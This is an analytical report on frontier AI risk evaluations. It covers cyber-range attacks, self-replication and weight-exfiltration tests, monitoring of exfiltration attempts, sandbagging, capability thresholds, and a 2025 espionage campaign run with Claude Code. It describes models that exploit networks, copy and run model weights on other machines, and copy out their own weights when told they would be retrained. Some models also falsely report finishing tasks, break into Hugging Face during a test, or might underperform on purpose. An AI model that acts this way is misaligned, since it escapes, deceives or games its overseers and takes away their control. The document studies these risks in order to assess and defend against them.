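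Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found more limited abilities. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The two evaluations can both be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but nobody was watching it, and the routing fault had removed its outer layer. The definition matters because OpenAI's highest cyber-risk rating applies to models that can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The institute said that Zero Energy supported giving both Astra models that rating.

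### Signs of planning in the runs

The strongest evidence that the Astra models plan comes from how they solved Zero Energy. It had no planted route, so they could not just search for the weakness the builders had in mind. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Zorz, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had never seen this behaviour in its ranges. This supports the planning premise, because the models carried out a sophisticated attack, at least in a simulation, and the institute's description of their work sounds very much like sophisticated planning.

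Comparing Zero Energy with the earlier ranges is complicated because both the models and the range changed. An agent has little reason to do original research when someone has left a weak route for it to find. Mythos Preview might have worked the same way on a network without one. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison because it attempted the same range and failed.

Irregular had found only small differences between Sol and GPT-6 Astra on single tasks. Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra averaged 100% on both. Yet on Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Astra may be much better at managing a long investigation, or the small differences may have added up over a long attack. A model that completed each step 85% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of getting through thirty steps without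 a failure. These explanations have different implications for planning, and the success rates can't show which is right. But Sol is also a reasoning model, so its failure shows that being able to reason in writing is not enough to succeed.

A solved run shows only that Astra can make at least *D* dependent decisions with written reasoning, where *D* is the number the attack requires. It cannot show whether Astra needed to reason in writing, and so whether Astra is like model B or model C in the forty-decision example.

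The length of the runs does not measure *D* either. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third as long as its median run, which took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's. Since the objective was the same each time, much of the work in a typical run must have been avoidable, whether it went on dead ends, slow methods or repeated checks. The fastest run gives the tightest upper limit on how much work the attack needed, and a better model may lower that limit again.

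Token totals exaggerate the amount of reasoning even more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second. Most of that was probably text the model read, since writing that much would require extraordinary speed, and an agent's software resends the record of its work to the model at each turn.

A flyer from SpecterOps (2026), which worked on Zero Energy, says its environments "require long-term reasoning", and OpenAI says its 15 internal ranges require the model to construct a plan. SpecterOps was advertising a product, though it also knows how experienced professionals get through its networks. But people plan partly because trying everything would cost too much. An agent that costs about $11 an hour to run, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its median run, can try far more things before it needs a good plan. A human expert's need for a plan is therefore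 only weak evidence that a model needs one.

The ranges may also understate how much planning a severe attack would take. No one responds to alarms, so a model can act first and think about the consequences later. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to consider what each action would reveal, and sometimes has to give up the quickest route. Korbak and colleagues most expected hard reasoning to be necessary for stealthy harms, and the range results provide the least evidence about these harms. Irregular's tests of evasion suggest that models are weaker at it than at other attack skills, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. RAND's researchers concluded that tests of attacking ability should include active defenders, and the institute said in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time responses.

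A monitor of the models' actions on Zero Energy could have read the code of the tools they built and the commands they used in their experiments, even if the models had written down none of their reasoning. But it would have had to infer the purpose of each tool and command, which may be hard when the same command could be part of an attack or an ordinary security test.

The institute plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. Comparing the results should show how much harder the attack is when the model has to break in first. If the testers also repeated both tests with the models' written reasoning restricted, they could find out whether a foothold makes the attack easy enough for a model to complete without writing out a plan.

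## Tests of self-replication and weight exfiltration

A cyber range test is complete once the model takes over the network. To escape its developer, a model would also have to find its own weights, move them to another machine, obtain hardware that can run them, and keep that hardware running once people started looking for it. Korbak and colleagues' inability premise covered exfiltration as well as cyberattack.

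Testers list the abilities that self-replication requires and build a contained test for each one, because a real attempt that succeeded would leave copies of the model on machines they don't control. Since 2026, some researchers have also run the whole sequence inside sealed networks of deliberately vulnerable machines. These networks lack much of what would make replication hard elsewhere.

### METR's twelve tasks

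METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals, ran an early set of tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its weights and supporting software on new systems, improve itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

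METR left exfiltration out of the definition because it wanted a threshold that would still be useful for judging risk after a model's weights had been leaked or stolen, when the model would no longer need to exfiltrate them. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models.

Kinniment and colleagues built three agents from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. The hardest included retraining an open model to handle longer texts and carrying out a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that could replicate should have been able to pass most or all of them. People watched the runs and intercepted actions that would have affected outsiders. They also overwrote the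 models' refusals, since the aim was to measure ability.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they could not overcome the difficulties they met. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but based its email on research about a different person with the same name as the target. In UK AISI's later experiments with hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed even when it had a sound plan.

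OpenAI got a similar result with GPT-4o, which scored 0% in 100 trials on the company's replication tasks but completed some of the substeps. METR warned that its own tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models, and that further training of the existing ones might produce much more competent agents.

### RepliBench

In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tests with 86 tasks in 20 families. They adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out which combinations of events could lead to an accident. The researchers started from successful replication and repeatedly split it into the abilities it requires until they reached something they could test. This gave them four domains.

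| Domain | An example of a task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks | Strong on cloud services and cryptocurrency, but models failed the identity check |
| Exfiltrating weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Success under simple security, difficulty with more realistic defences |
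| Replicating onto computers | Set up working copies across a network, then see whether a copy can do the same | Weak |
| Persisting there | Build a system for controlling a network of machines to a fixed specification | Weak, especially at setting up durable deployments |

The identity check simulated the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account. The models did well on tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

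Black and colleagues tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on Pass@10 in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest variants. Pass@10 is a generous measure because it counts a task as solved even if nine of ten attempts fail, while a single failure might end a real attempt at self-replication.

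Other features of the tests could have made the models look less capable than they were. According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, some models reported completing a task when they had taken no action. Others identified the test as a simulation and then refused to continue, or skipped the parts of a task that seemed unethical. These runs count as failures but don't show that the model lacked the skill.

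In its trends report of December 2025, UK AISI gave results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies of themselves and keeping them running.

No public RepliBench score has turned up for the strongest models of 2026, including Mythos Preview and the two Astra models. The *RepliBench* entry on TakeoverBench, a public tracker, had gone 13 months without an update, and its latest result was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores may be missing partly because Anthropic and OpenAI no longer use replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards or release, and so have less need to publish them. The newest models would probably score far above 60%, given their progress on cyber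 tests, but this is a guess from related skills.

### From the parts to the whole

AISI designed RepliBench so that failing any of the component tasks means a model probably can't replicate itself, at least by the routes the tests cover, but passing them all doesn't show that it can.

If replication had four stages, and a model had a 60% chance of succeeding at each one independently of the others, it would complete all four on the first try about 13% of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>). These numbers are hypothetical, not the institute's scores.

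If a model could try each stage three times, and the tries were independent, its chance of passing a stage would rise from 60% to about 94%, and its chance of passing all four from 13% to 77%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that fails for lack of some knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason.

The stages may also be correlated. The model might handle one kind of server well and another badly, so that it either passes all four stages or fails all four. It would then complete the whole sequence 60% of the time without any retries. At the other extreme, every attempt might fail at least one stage, and the model would never complete the sequence. In general, if the chances of success at *n* stages are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the chance of passing them all is at most the smallest of these and at least their sum minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that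 number is negative.

| Success at each of four stages | Lowest possible for the whole | If the stages are independent | Highest possible for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 99% | 96% | 96% | 99% |

Middling scores on the separate parts are therefore compatible with almost any chance of completing the whole process. Near-perfect scores would show that a model could complete it only if the tests were as hard as the real stages, and UK AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of them. Separate tests also start the model each time on a machine that the testers have set up properly. In a real attempt, each stage would start from the results of the previous one, including any mistakes the model had made.

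Later tests also divide the task into parts. *SOCK* (2025) grades a model's ability to replicate separately from its ability to persist. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines success rates on subtasks, such as finding the weights and copying files between machines, into one estimate of replication ability. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how the subtasks fit together, which researchers can only learn from complete runs.

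### Complete runs in sealed networks

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In each run, an agent had to break into a server with a known type of weakness, copy a model's weights and the agent software onto it, and start the model there. The run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Such a copy is roughly what *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls a complete replica, which includes the weights, the application code and the software environment needed to run them.

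The researchers recorded how many runs reached each of eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for making the copy. Their results for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus show that success on parts of the task can be a poor predictor of success on the whole. The averages below are calculated from the published counts and exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Full control of the target | Average over the eight milestones | Working copy |
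|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 95% | 81% |

Opus 4 broke into the server every time and almost always found the weights, but it copied them to the target in only eight of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 usually copied the weights but then got stuck at the last step, which was getting the copied model to respond. Opus 4's average score was about 70% of Opus 4.6's, but it produced a working copy less than a tenth as often. The average scores show steady progress but not the jump in working copies in the last column.

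The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B completed all nine steps, including the handover from one agent to another, in just nine of 47 runs (19%), even though its average success rate per step was 85%, counting only the runs that had reached the step before. The individual step rates multiply to exactly the overall success rate because each is conditional on the earlier successes. RepliBench scores are not conditional in this way, so multiplying them gives only a guess.

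Half of the runs that gained full control of the server failed at the handover, when the agent that had broken in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to file transfers timing out or the agent running out of room for its record of the work, "rather than capability limits". Running out of room is arguably a capability limit when the ability in question is finishing long jobs. But neither explanation suggests that the model failed to come up with a plan.

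A much smaller Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), succeeded in 33% of runs, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison is loose because the Qwen models split the work between two agents, each with a fresh record, while the closed models did everything in one session. The closed models, including Opus 4.6 with its 81% success rate, also copied and installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B rather than their own, because outside researchers have no access to the weights of Claude or GPT.

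In another experiment, the smaller Qwen model started from a single prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. It made these three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In a more systematic test of chains of copies, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third. At rates like these, most chains would end quickly unless each copy could make many attempts.

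The targets were easy to compromise because each had one simple weakness, no defensive software, and login details stored where a real application would rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent where the target was and made sure the target had the graphics processors needed to run the copy. They think finding such machines on the internet is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they did not test whether the agent could do this.

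Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did use a variety of machines in a larger test, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. The worm used open-weight language models, which it ran on the computers it had captured, to work out a separate attack for each machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results of fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

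In those runs, copying was easier than gaining access. The worm spread to 88% of the machines on which it had gained elevated access, but it never gained that access on about 30% of the network. Opus 4, by contrast, always broke in but could rarely make the copy. The hardest stage evidently depends on the model, the target and what the attacker has to move, so it isn't safe to rely on any one stage to stop an attack. The network was again deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy.

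In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported on cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which studied internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

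Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its historical rate. They thought copies on household devices might take days to double in number but would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central point to switch off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quoted Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay."

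These results count against the 2025 view that models could not replicate, but they are weak evidence about planning. Palisade's prompt told the agent to break into the server, collect the login details and start a second agent to make the copy, so people had supplied the outline of the plan. Each new copy received the same prompt. The model still had to choose a method for each step and recover from errors, but it could see the result of every command. Some of that may take real reasoning, but a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded a third of the time, which suggests that copying a model onto an undefended machine does not take much reasoning.

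These experiments also mostly involve models whose weights are already public, so nobody needs to steal them. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. A developer's monitoring would not detect any of this activity.

### Copying weights out of a developer's systems

A closed model's weights must be copied out before the later stages of self-replication are possible. RepliBench tested this step in 2025 under increasingly strong security measures, and the models had trouble with the more realistic ones. No more recent public score has been found for copying weights out under security comparable to a leading laboratory's. Escaping a test environment does not show that a model can do this. Air and colleagues mention that Mythos Preview escaped one, but without copying out its weights.

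Several experiments test models' willingness to replicate or exfiltrate their weights rather than their ability to do so. In one that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This controlled test provides little evidence of how the model would have done against real security. As of December 2025, UK AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

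The best public evidence on ability is a developer's judgement about its own model. In a 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that leaking the weights undetected would "take considerable planning and knowledge of our systems." The company also thought a model attempting this would probably have to make its intention obvious in its chain of thought. This is very close to Korbak and colleagues' argument, applied to one model and one company's defences. But Anthropic had not tested this claim by removing the chain of thought, and it considered monitoring only a weak protection against exfiltration.

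In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the models they tested were good enough at stealth to be a serious concern. That finding now seems less secure, because Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still struggled with subtlety, but less than earlier models did.

Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model not getting many tries. Anthropic expected the first steps of an exfiltration to look highly suspicious, and a failed attempt to give staff enough warning to strengthen their defences. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and overseers catch each failed attempt with probability *c* and then stop the model for good, a model that keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped has an overall chance of success of *p* / (*p* + *c* − *pc*). With *p* at 10%, a model that is never caught will eventually succeed. Its chance falls to 18% if overseers catch half of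 the failures, and to 11% if they catch nine in ten. A fairly unreliable monitor can therefore remove most of the benefit of retrying, but monitoring for failed attempts cannot stop a model that succeeds the first time.

A monitor can look for self-replication without reading the model's reasoning. Palisade's agents had to transfer about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model, and Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual use of graphics processors among the signs that could reveal a replicating agent. But they point out that such transfers are routine in AI work, so a monitor would have to distinguish theft from ordinary traffic.

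Anthropic considered the later stages harder than the first for Mythos Preview, judging that running a self-sufficient operation outside the company while avoiding detection was "likely near or beyond the limits" of the model's abilities. A successful exfiltration could still do damage if the model then failed to sustain itself, because criminals or a foreign government might steal the weights from a less secure server. The later stages offer no protection against such a theft, since only the first has to succeed for it to happen.

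The judgement dates from the spring of 2026 and covers one model. In the system card for its later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. That rating covers many kinds of harm, and it is unclear from the rating how much of the change, if any, comes from exfiltration.

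Broad access would make exfiltration easier to plan, as it does other harms. An agent that writes and runs Anthropic's code needs, for that work, some of the knowledge of the company's systems that an outsider would have to piece together.

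## What a result establishes and how it becomes a threshold

Until 2026, developers had reason to think their models would not cause a catastrophic cyberattack, because the models weren't good enough at hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities, gives "our models' own limitations" as the grounds for confidence up to then. That confidence came from tests that models had failed, and a failed test is much harder to interpret than a passed one.

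### What passes and failures show

A genuine pass shows that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, but it can be hard to tell whether a pass is genuine. On one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task description, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used it to run its own code. OpenAI gives this as an example of how exposure to old flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the benchmark is meant to measure exploit development, and here the score partly reflects memory.

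A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than a success of how much planning the task needs. Suppose a task requires familiarity with an obscure file format, a working debugger, eight hours of effort and a chain of thirty inferences. A model that lacks any one of these will score zero, so the score doesn't show that the harm needs longer reasoning than the model can manage. The models that failed RepliBench's simulated identity checks, for instance, may have planned well enough and lacked something else.

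Refusals alone can determine whether a model's score crosses a threshold. On a 60-question biology test that OpenAI uses, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI takes as a warning sign. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, so its true score could be above or below 80%.

The time limit can also affect the result. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and build a working attack from them. They supervised the run but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the released version's protections. Adapting the attack to the released version took another 12 hours. A team that stopped the run after a day would have reported that Astra couldn't do it.

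To show that a failure was due to reasoning, testers would have to supply everything else the task needs and change only the amount of reasoning. OpenAI came fairly close to this by running Astra on ExploitBench at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model writes to itself. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest level tested. This may mean that exploiting a known flaw takes little written planning, but a model that remembered the flaws would get the same score, and the low setting still lets Astra write some reasoning.

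OpenAI treats its results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because a better prompt or a longer run might turn a failure into a success. It tries to raise that bound by testing at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. A model that can't cause a given harm by itself may still be enough for a user who could nearly cause it already. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, compares the route to such a harm to a ladder that an expert or a government has already partly built, with AI adding some of the missing rungs.

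Even if a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, its real success rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. GPT-4o's 100 failures in 100 trials on OpenAI's replication tasks were compatible with a success rate of almost 3%. This upper limit is much higher when there are only a few tests. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges from Irregular that involve real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 but none of the seven in the "Elite" group. If those seven were a random sample of very hard targets, Astra might still be able to break into about a third of such targets, and an attacker could search for the vulnerable ones.

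### Saturated tests and deliberate failures

According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag tests and another benchmark it had used to decide whether models had reached its High level, because models were scoring near the maximum.

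A saturated test can still show that a model is above a certain level, but not how far above, so it can't support a claim that the model is below the next level. The tests that replace saturated ones may soon be saturated too. Besides getting full marks on ExploitBench, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a new test of analysing programs without their source code, when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 68.7%. Sandbox Bench, one of OpenAI's newer tests, had more room left. Astra broke 10 of its 22 targets, which are modelled on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally, and Sol broke one.

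All of these inferences assume that the model is trying. Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, undermines findings of inability much more than findings of ability, since a model can easily fail on purpose but can't fake a working exploit. The possibility of sandbagging therefore doesn't weaken OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is dangerous at hacking, but it could undermine the company's conclusion that Astra remains below the High level for AI self-improvement.

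One way to check for sandbagging is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how, when METR tested GPT-5 before its release, an AI review of the model's chain of thought helped establish that it was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The evidence that a model lacked dangerous abilities thus depended partly on its chain of thought being informative, so inability and monitoring were never fully separate lines of defence. OpenAI now thinks it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. Failing a test usually takes less reasoning than passing it, so the argument from necessity offers little help in detecting sandbagging.

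The framework suggests responding to sandbagging either by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could really do. The second option is always available, but a cautious enough limit would put most strong models over most thresholds.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For its automated tests, OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and experts can investigate further. Because no score triggers a rating by itself, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

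The OpenAI framework has two cyber levels.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | It removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Secure the model, and have safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
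| Critical | Without human help, it develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or it devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, starting from only a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

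Neither level's definition mentions planning. The second condition for Critical comes close, because a model given only a general goal has to work out the steps itself. But a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, so one that is superb at exploits could in principle be rated Critical even if it is mediocre at running a campaign. Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerns the first condition.

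Apart from the benchmarks, the main evidence was the browser attack and a similar test on a hardened operating system. In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws and gain full control from an ordinary user account. The best evidence for the second condition at the time was Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Astra solved nine of its ten long attack scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts overall, 32 percentage points more than Sol. Zero Energy added to the evidence for this condition in December.

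The wording specifies "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's own experts reported on one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target. The rating was therefore a judgement call. OpenAI arguably chose the more cautious option, which seems right when safeguards take weeks to build and the evidence increasingly points to greater capability. It had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity only in February.

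On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

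OpenAI's halt was narrower than the one the framework describes. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest, which complies with the rule only if those controls count as the missing Critical standard. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level of capability, but in August 2026 it was still planning the revision.

OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved weights, isolated its training systems and began monitoring every internal use of the model with tools, including its chain of thought. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests from outside users. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5%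 of a set of prompts designed to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. A version of the monitoring also runs on most outside use of Astra with tools. It can pause or end a conversation, but because it runs alongside the agent, it may react only after a harmful action.

These measures restrict who can use the ability, but the model keeps it. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access, and 92% for vetted defenders with Daybreak Blue access. Anyone who stole the weights would avoid most of these restrictions.

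### Thresholds at other companies

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before the report. Cyberattack is not a separate category, so Astra's Critical rating has no direct counterpart in the report, and readers cannot rank the two companies' models by comparing their labels.

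The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined a cyber threshold by how much a model would add to the severe harm attackers could do. It dealt separately with models that might use their own reasoning to undermine human control.

Thresholds for autonomy are less settled than those for cyber capabilities. OpenAI lists autonomous replication and long-range autonomy as research categories, which it studies without a formal threshold. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control as well as for cyber offence.

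None of OpenAI's High or Critical levels concerns how much a model can do without a chain of thought, even though its own system card includes a UK AI Security Institute measurement that shows a large increase for Astra. Google DeepMind came closest in its 2025 framework. It suggested automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard, and expected to need something more once models could do the relevant reasoning in ways nobody could monitor. That is in effect a no-CoT threshold, but the framework did not include a measured level for determining when a model had crossed it.

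Anthropic's argument about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that its current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation the report lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had called the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

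METR examined the newer rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were less persuaded by safeguards and alignment training, which are supposed to keep the risk low when capabilities grow. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

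METR's review was fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's best guess is therefore not strong evidence that the risk was low. It is better evidence that, in the autumn of 2026, outside experts who had read the company's full case still found the models' weaknesses more reassuring than anything the company had done to address their capabilities.

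METR had much more access for its second review, which covered automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But METR had extensive private data and could still say only that a crossing was plausible, so a threshold this hard to assess may not give much warning.

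### When the ability appears

The chance of a given harm can be treated roughly as the product of three probabilities: that the model is able to cause it, that somebody (or the model itself) tries if it is able, and that nothing stops the attempt. If these are 1%, 5% and 20%, the chance of harm is one in 10,000. If testing then shows that the model is able, the first probability becomes 100% and the chance of harm rises to one in 100. The product of the other two would have to fall a hundredfold to restore the earlier level of safety. These figures are invented, but any safety argument that relied heavily on inability leaves a large gap for the other two factors to fill once the model is shown to be able.

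It also matters when the ability appears. Astra was already in training in July, before the August results that led OpenAI to tighten its controls. A model acquires an ability during training, but its developer finds out only at the next good test. Until then, the developer relies on an argument that no longer holds. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of cyber ability, so testing can itself be dangerous if the developer underestimates the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, takes the position that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

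OpenAI had listed five kinds of claim that could show a misaligned model is safe enough: it can't carry out the harmful task by itself, it reliably acts on human values, it follows instructions, people and AI systems oversee it effectively, or it lacks the access it would need. With Astra, the first claim no longer holds for cyberattacks. OpenAI now prioritizes alignment, backed by monitoring and isolation. The monitoring partly depends on what the model writes in its chain of thought.

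Korbak and colleagues designed their argument for this situation. They concede that the model can cause the harm, and argue instead that it can't do so without writing its plan down. Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities is similar. But both are still claims about what a model can't do, so developers will have to support them with tests that models fail. A model that fails without its chain of thought may have been unable to do the reasoning, but it may also have lacked time, a tool or a good prompt, or had some reason not to try.

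## How much planning real intrusions took

Real intrusions also test the planning premise, the forecast that systems able to cause severe harm will use sophisticated planning. The relevant facts about each intrusion are how serious the harm was, how long a plan it needed, and whether a person or the model did the planning. Who did the planning matters because a monitor can find a plan in a model's chain of thought only if the model made the plan or has information about it. As with the cyber ranges, a shorter plan than the recorded one might also have worked.

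### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, two months after Korbak and colleagues published their argument, Anthropic detected a spying operation that did most of its hacking with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The harm was serious, since the intruders took data from high-value targets, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests losses near the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

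People chose the targets and had to give permission before Claude moved from scouting to breaking in, used stolen login details to go further into a network, or took the final selection of data. Claude did the work in between.

| Stretch of work | Claude's time | Operators' time | What the operators decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting a foothold | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
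| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | Which data to take |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure measures effort, so the operators may have done much more than 10–20% of the planning. Choosing a government agency as the target and deciding what to steal from it might take an operator ten minutes, but those decisions largely determine that the work is espionage.

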